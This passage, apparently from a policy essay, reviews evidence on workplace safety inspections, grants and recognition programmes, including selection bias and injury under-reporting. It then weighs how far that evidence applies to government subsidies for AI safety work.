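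A government can also send inspectors and make employers pay for the repairs. Inspections are hard to evaluate for the same reason grants are. More than half of the inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal regulator, follow complaints, injuries or referrals. Even a study that carefully matches inspected workplaces with others can be highly inaccurate, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014).

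California's state regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower compensation costs. In the study, inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, wages, sales or the firms' survival.

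The 9 percent figure for inspections and Ohio's 66 percent cover different groups. An inspection can affect everyone at a workplace, while Ohio counted only the workers who used the new equipment. They made up about 35 percent of staff at a typical small employer and 15 percent at a large one, and their colleagues had claim rates about 70 percent higher. Across the whole workforce, Ohio's estimates imply a fall of roughly 19 percent at small employers and 5 percent at large ones. A single inspection may therefore be about as effective as a grant, and the evidence for inspections is much better.

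A later field experiment suggests that some safety improvements need neither fines nor large payments. In *Collaboration Workplace Practice Adoption and Performance*, Brahm et al. (2026) encouraged managers and workers to collaborate on safety, in an experiment with 12,761 small and medium-sized firms. Firms did more safety training and had fewer and less severe accidents. The effect was stronger where firms faced little competition, which is discouraging for an industry as competitive as frontier AI.

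### Members that were already safe

OSHA also rewards good employers with recognition. Workplaces that join its Voluntary Protection Programs get a flag and a listing on OSHA's website. Arbel cites their injury rates, about 50 percent below industry averages, as evidence that such honours work and as support for prestige awards for AI developers.

The figure doesn't measure the effect of joining, because a workplace has to meet the programme's standards before it can join, and OSHA normally expects its injury rate to be no higher than its industry's average. Suppose half the workplaces in an industry have two injuries a year per 100 workers and the other half have six. If only the safer half can join, members' rates will be 50 percent below the industry average of four before the programme has changed anything.

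Following members over time would be better but could mislead in the opposite direction. A workplace that qualified after a lucky run with few injuries would probably have more afterwards, making the programme look harmful. The fairest test would compare members with equally safe workplaces still waiting to join.

The programmes may still help, since some employers might improve in order to qualify, and a comparison of members before and after they join would miss those improvements. But a certificate for AI developers would also attract the most careful ones, so their good records would be poor evidence that the certificate works.

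### How far the evidence applies to AI

This evidence is stronger than the evidence on research credits in one important way, because it includes data on injuries as well as spending. An employer can relabel an ordinary purchase as safety equipment, but relabeling won't reduce injuries.

Injury counts can also be unreliable. *Silent alarms* (Angei, 2025) investigates the under-reporting of workplace injuries in Italy, and some Ohio employers may have paid bonuses to staff who reported no injuries. Better safety can also raise the count. Wurzelbacher and colleagues suggest that the safety visits made workers more aware of hazards and readier to report minor problems, which would explain why claims rose slightly while costs fell. An AI developer that improved its monitoring might likewise report more incidents than a careless rival.

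Serious AI accidents are also too rare to count in this way. The California study needed 818 workplaces to detect a 9 percent fall in injuries. If five AI developers each had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, a subsidy that halved that risk would raise the chance of a decade without a disaster from 61 to 78 percent. Congress could therefore learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the subsidy had worked. Evaluators could count smaller failures instead, but the Ohio visits had different effects on total claims and costs, so a change in minor incidents may be weak evidence of a change in severe ones.

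Harm that develops slowly causes a similar problem. Eight employers in the Ohio grant study bought ventilation equipment, and their claim costs rose. Lung disease can take many years to develop, so two years of claims could not have shown whether the equipment protected anyone.

Most of the other employers could buy a remedy that was already on sale. About three quarters of the Ohio grants paid for equipment that reduced strain from lifting and similar work. A consultant could recommend a hoist, and the bureau could confirm that it was in place. No comparable product exists to stop an AI model from deceiving its users. A government could similarly subsidise known precautions such as access controls, but the Ohio results offer little guidance on paying for research whose outcome nobody can predict.

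The biggest difference from AI safety is that workplace accidents mostly injure the firm's own staff, and the employer pays for some of the damage through lost work and insurance premiums. Many workplace safety projects therefore nearly pay for themselves, unlike AI safety work that mostly protects outsiders. Ohio's insurer also saves money when a grant prevents claims, while a tax authority would have no such stake in an AI developer's tests.

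The closest AI counterpart to a firm that receives a workplace safety grant is probably a small business that uses another company's model for customer service or office work. AI failures there may be frequent enough to count, many have known remedies, and the business bears part of the loss. If a government offered such businesses safety grants and had more applicants than it could fund, it could choose among them by lottery. It should track every applicant, including those that lost the lottery or dropped out, to learn whether the grants prevented failures.
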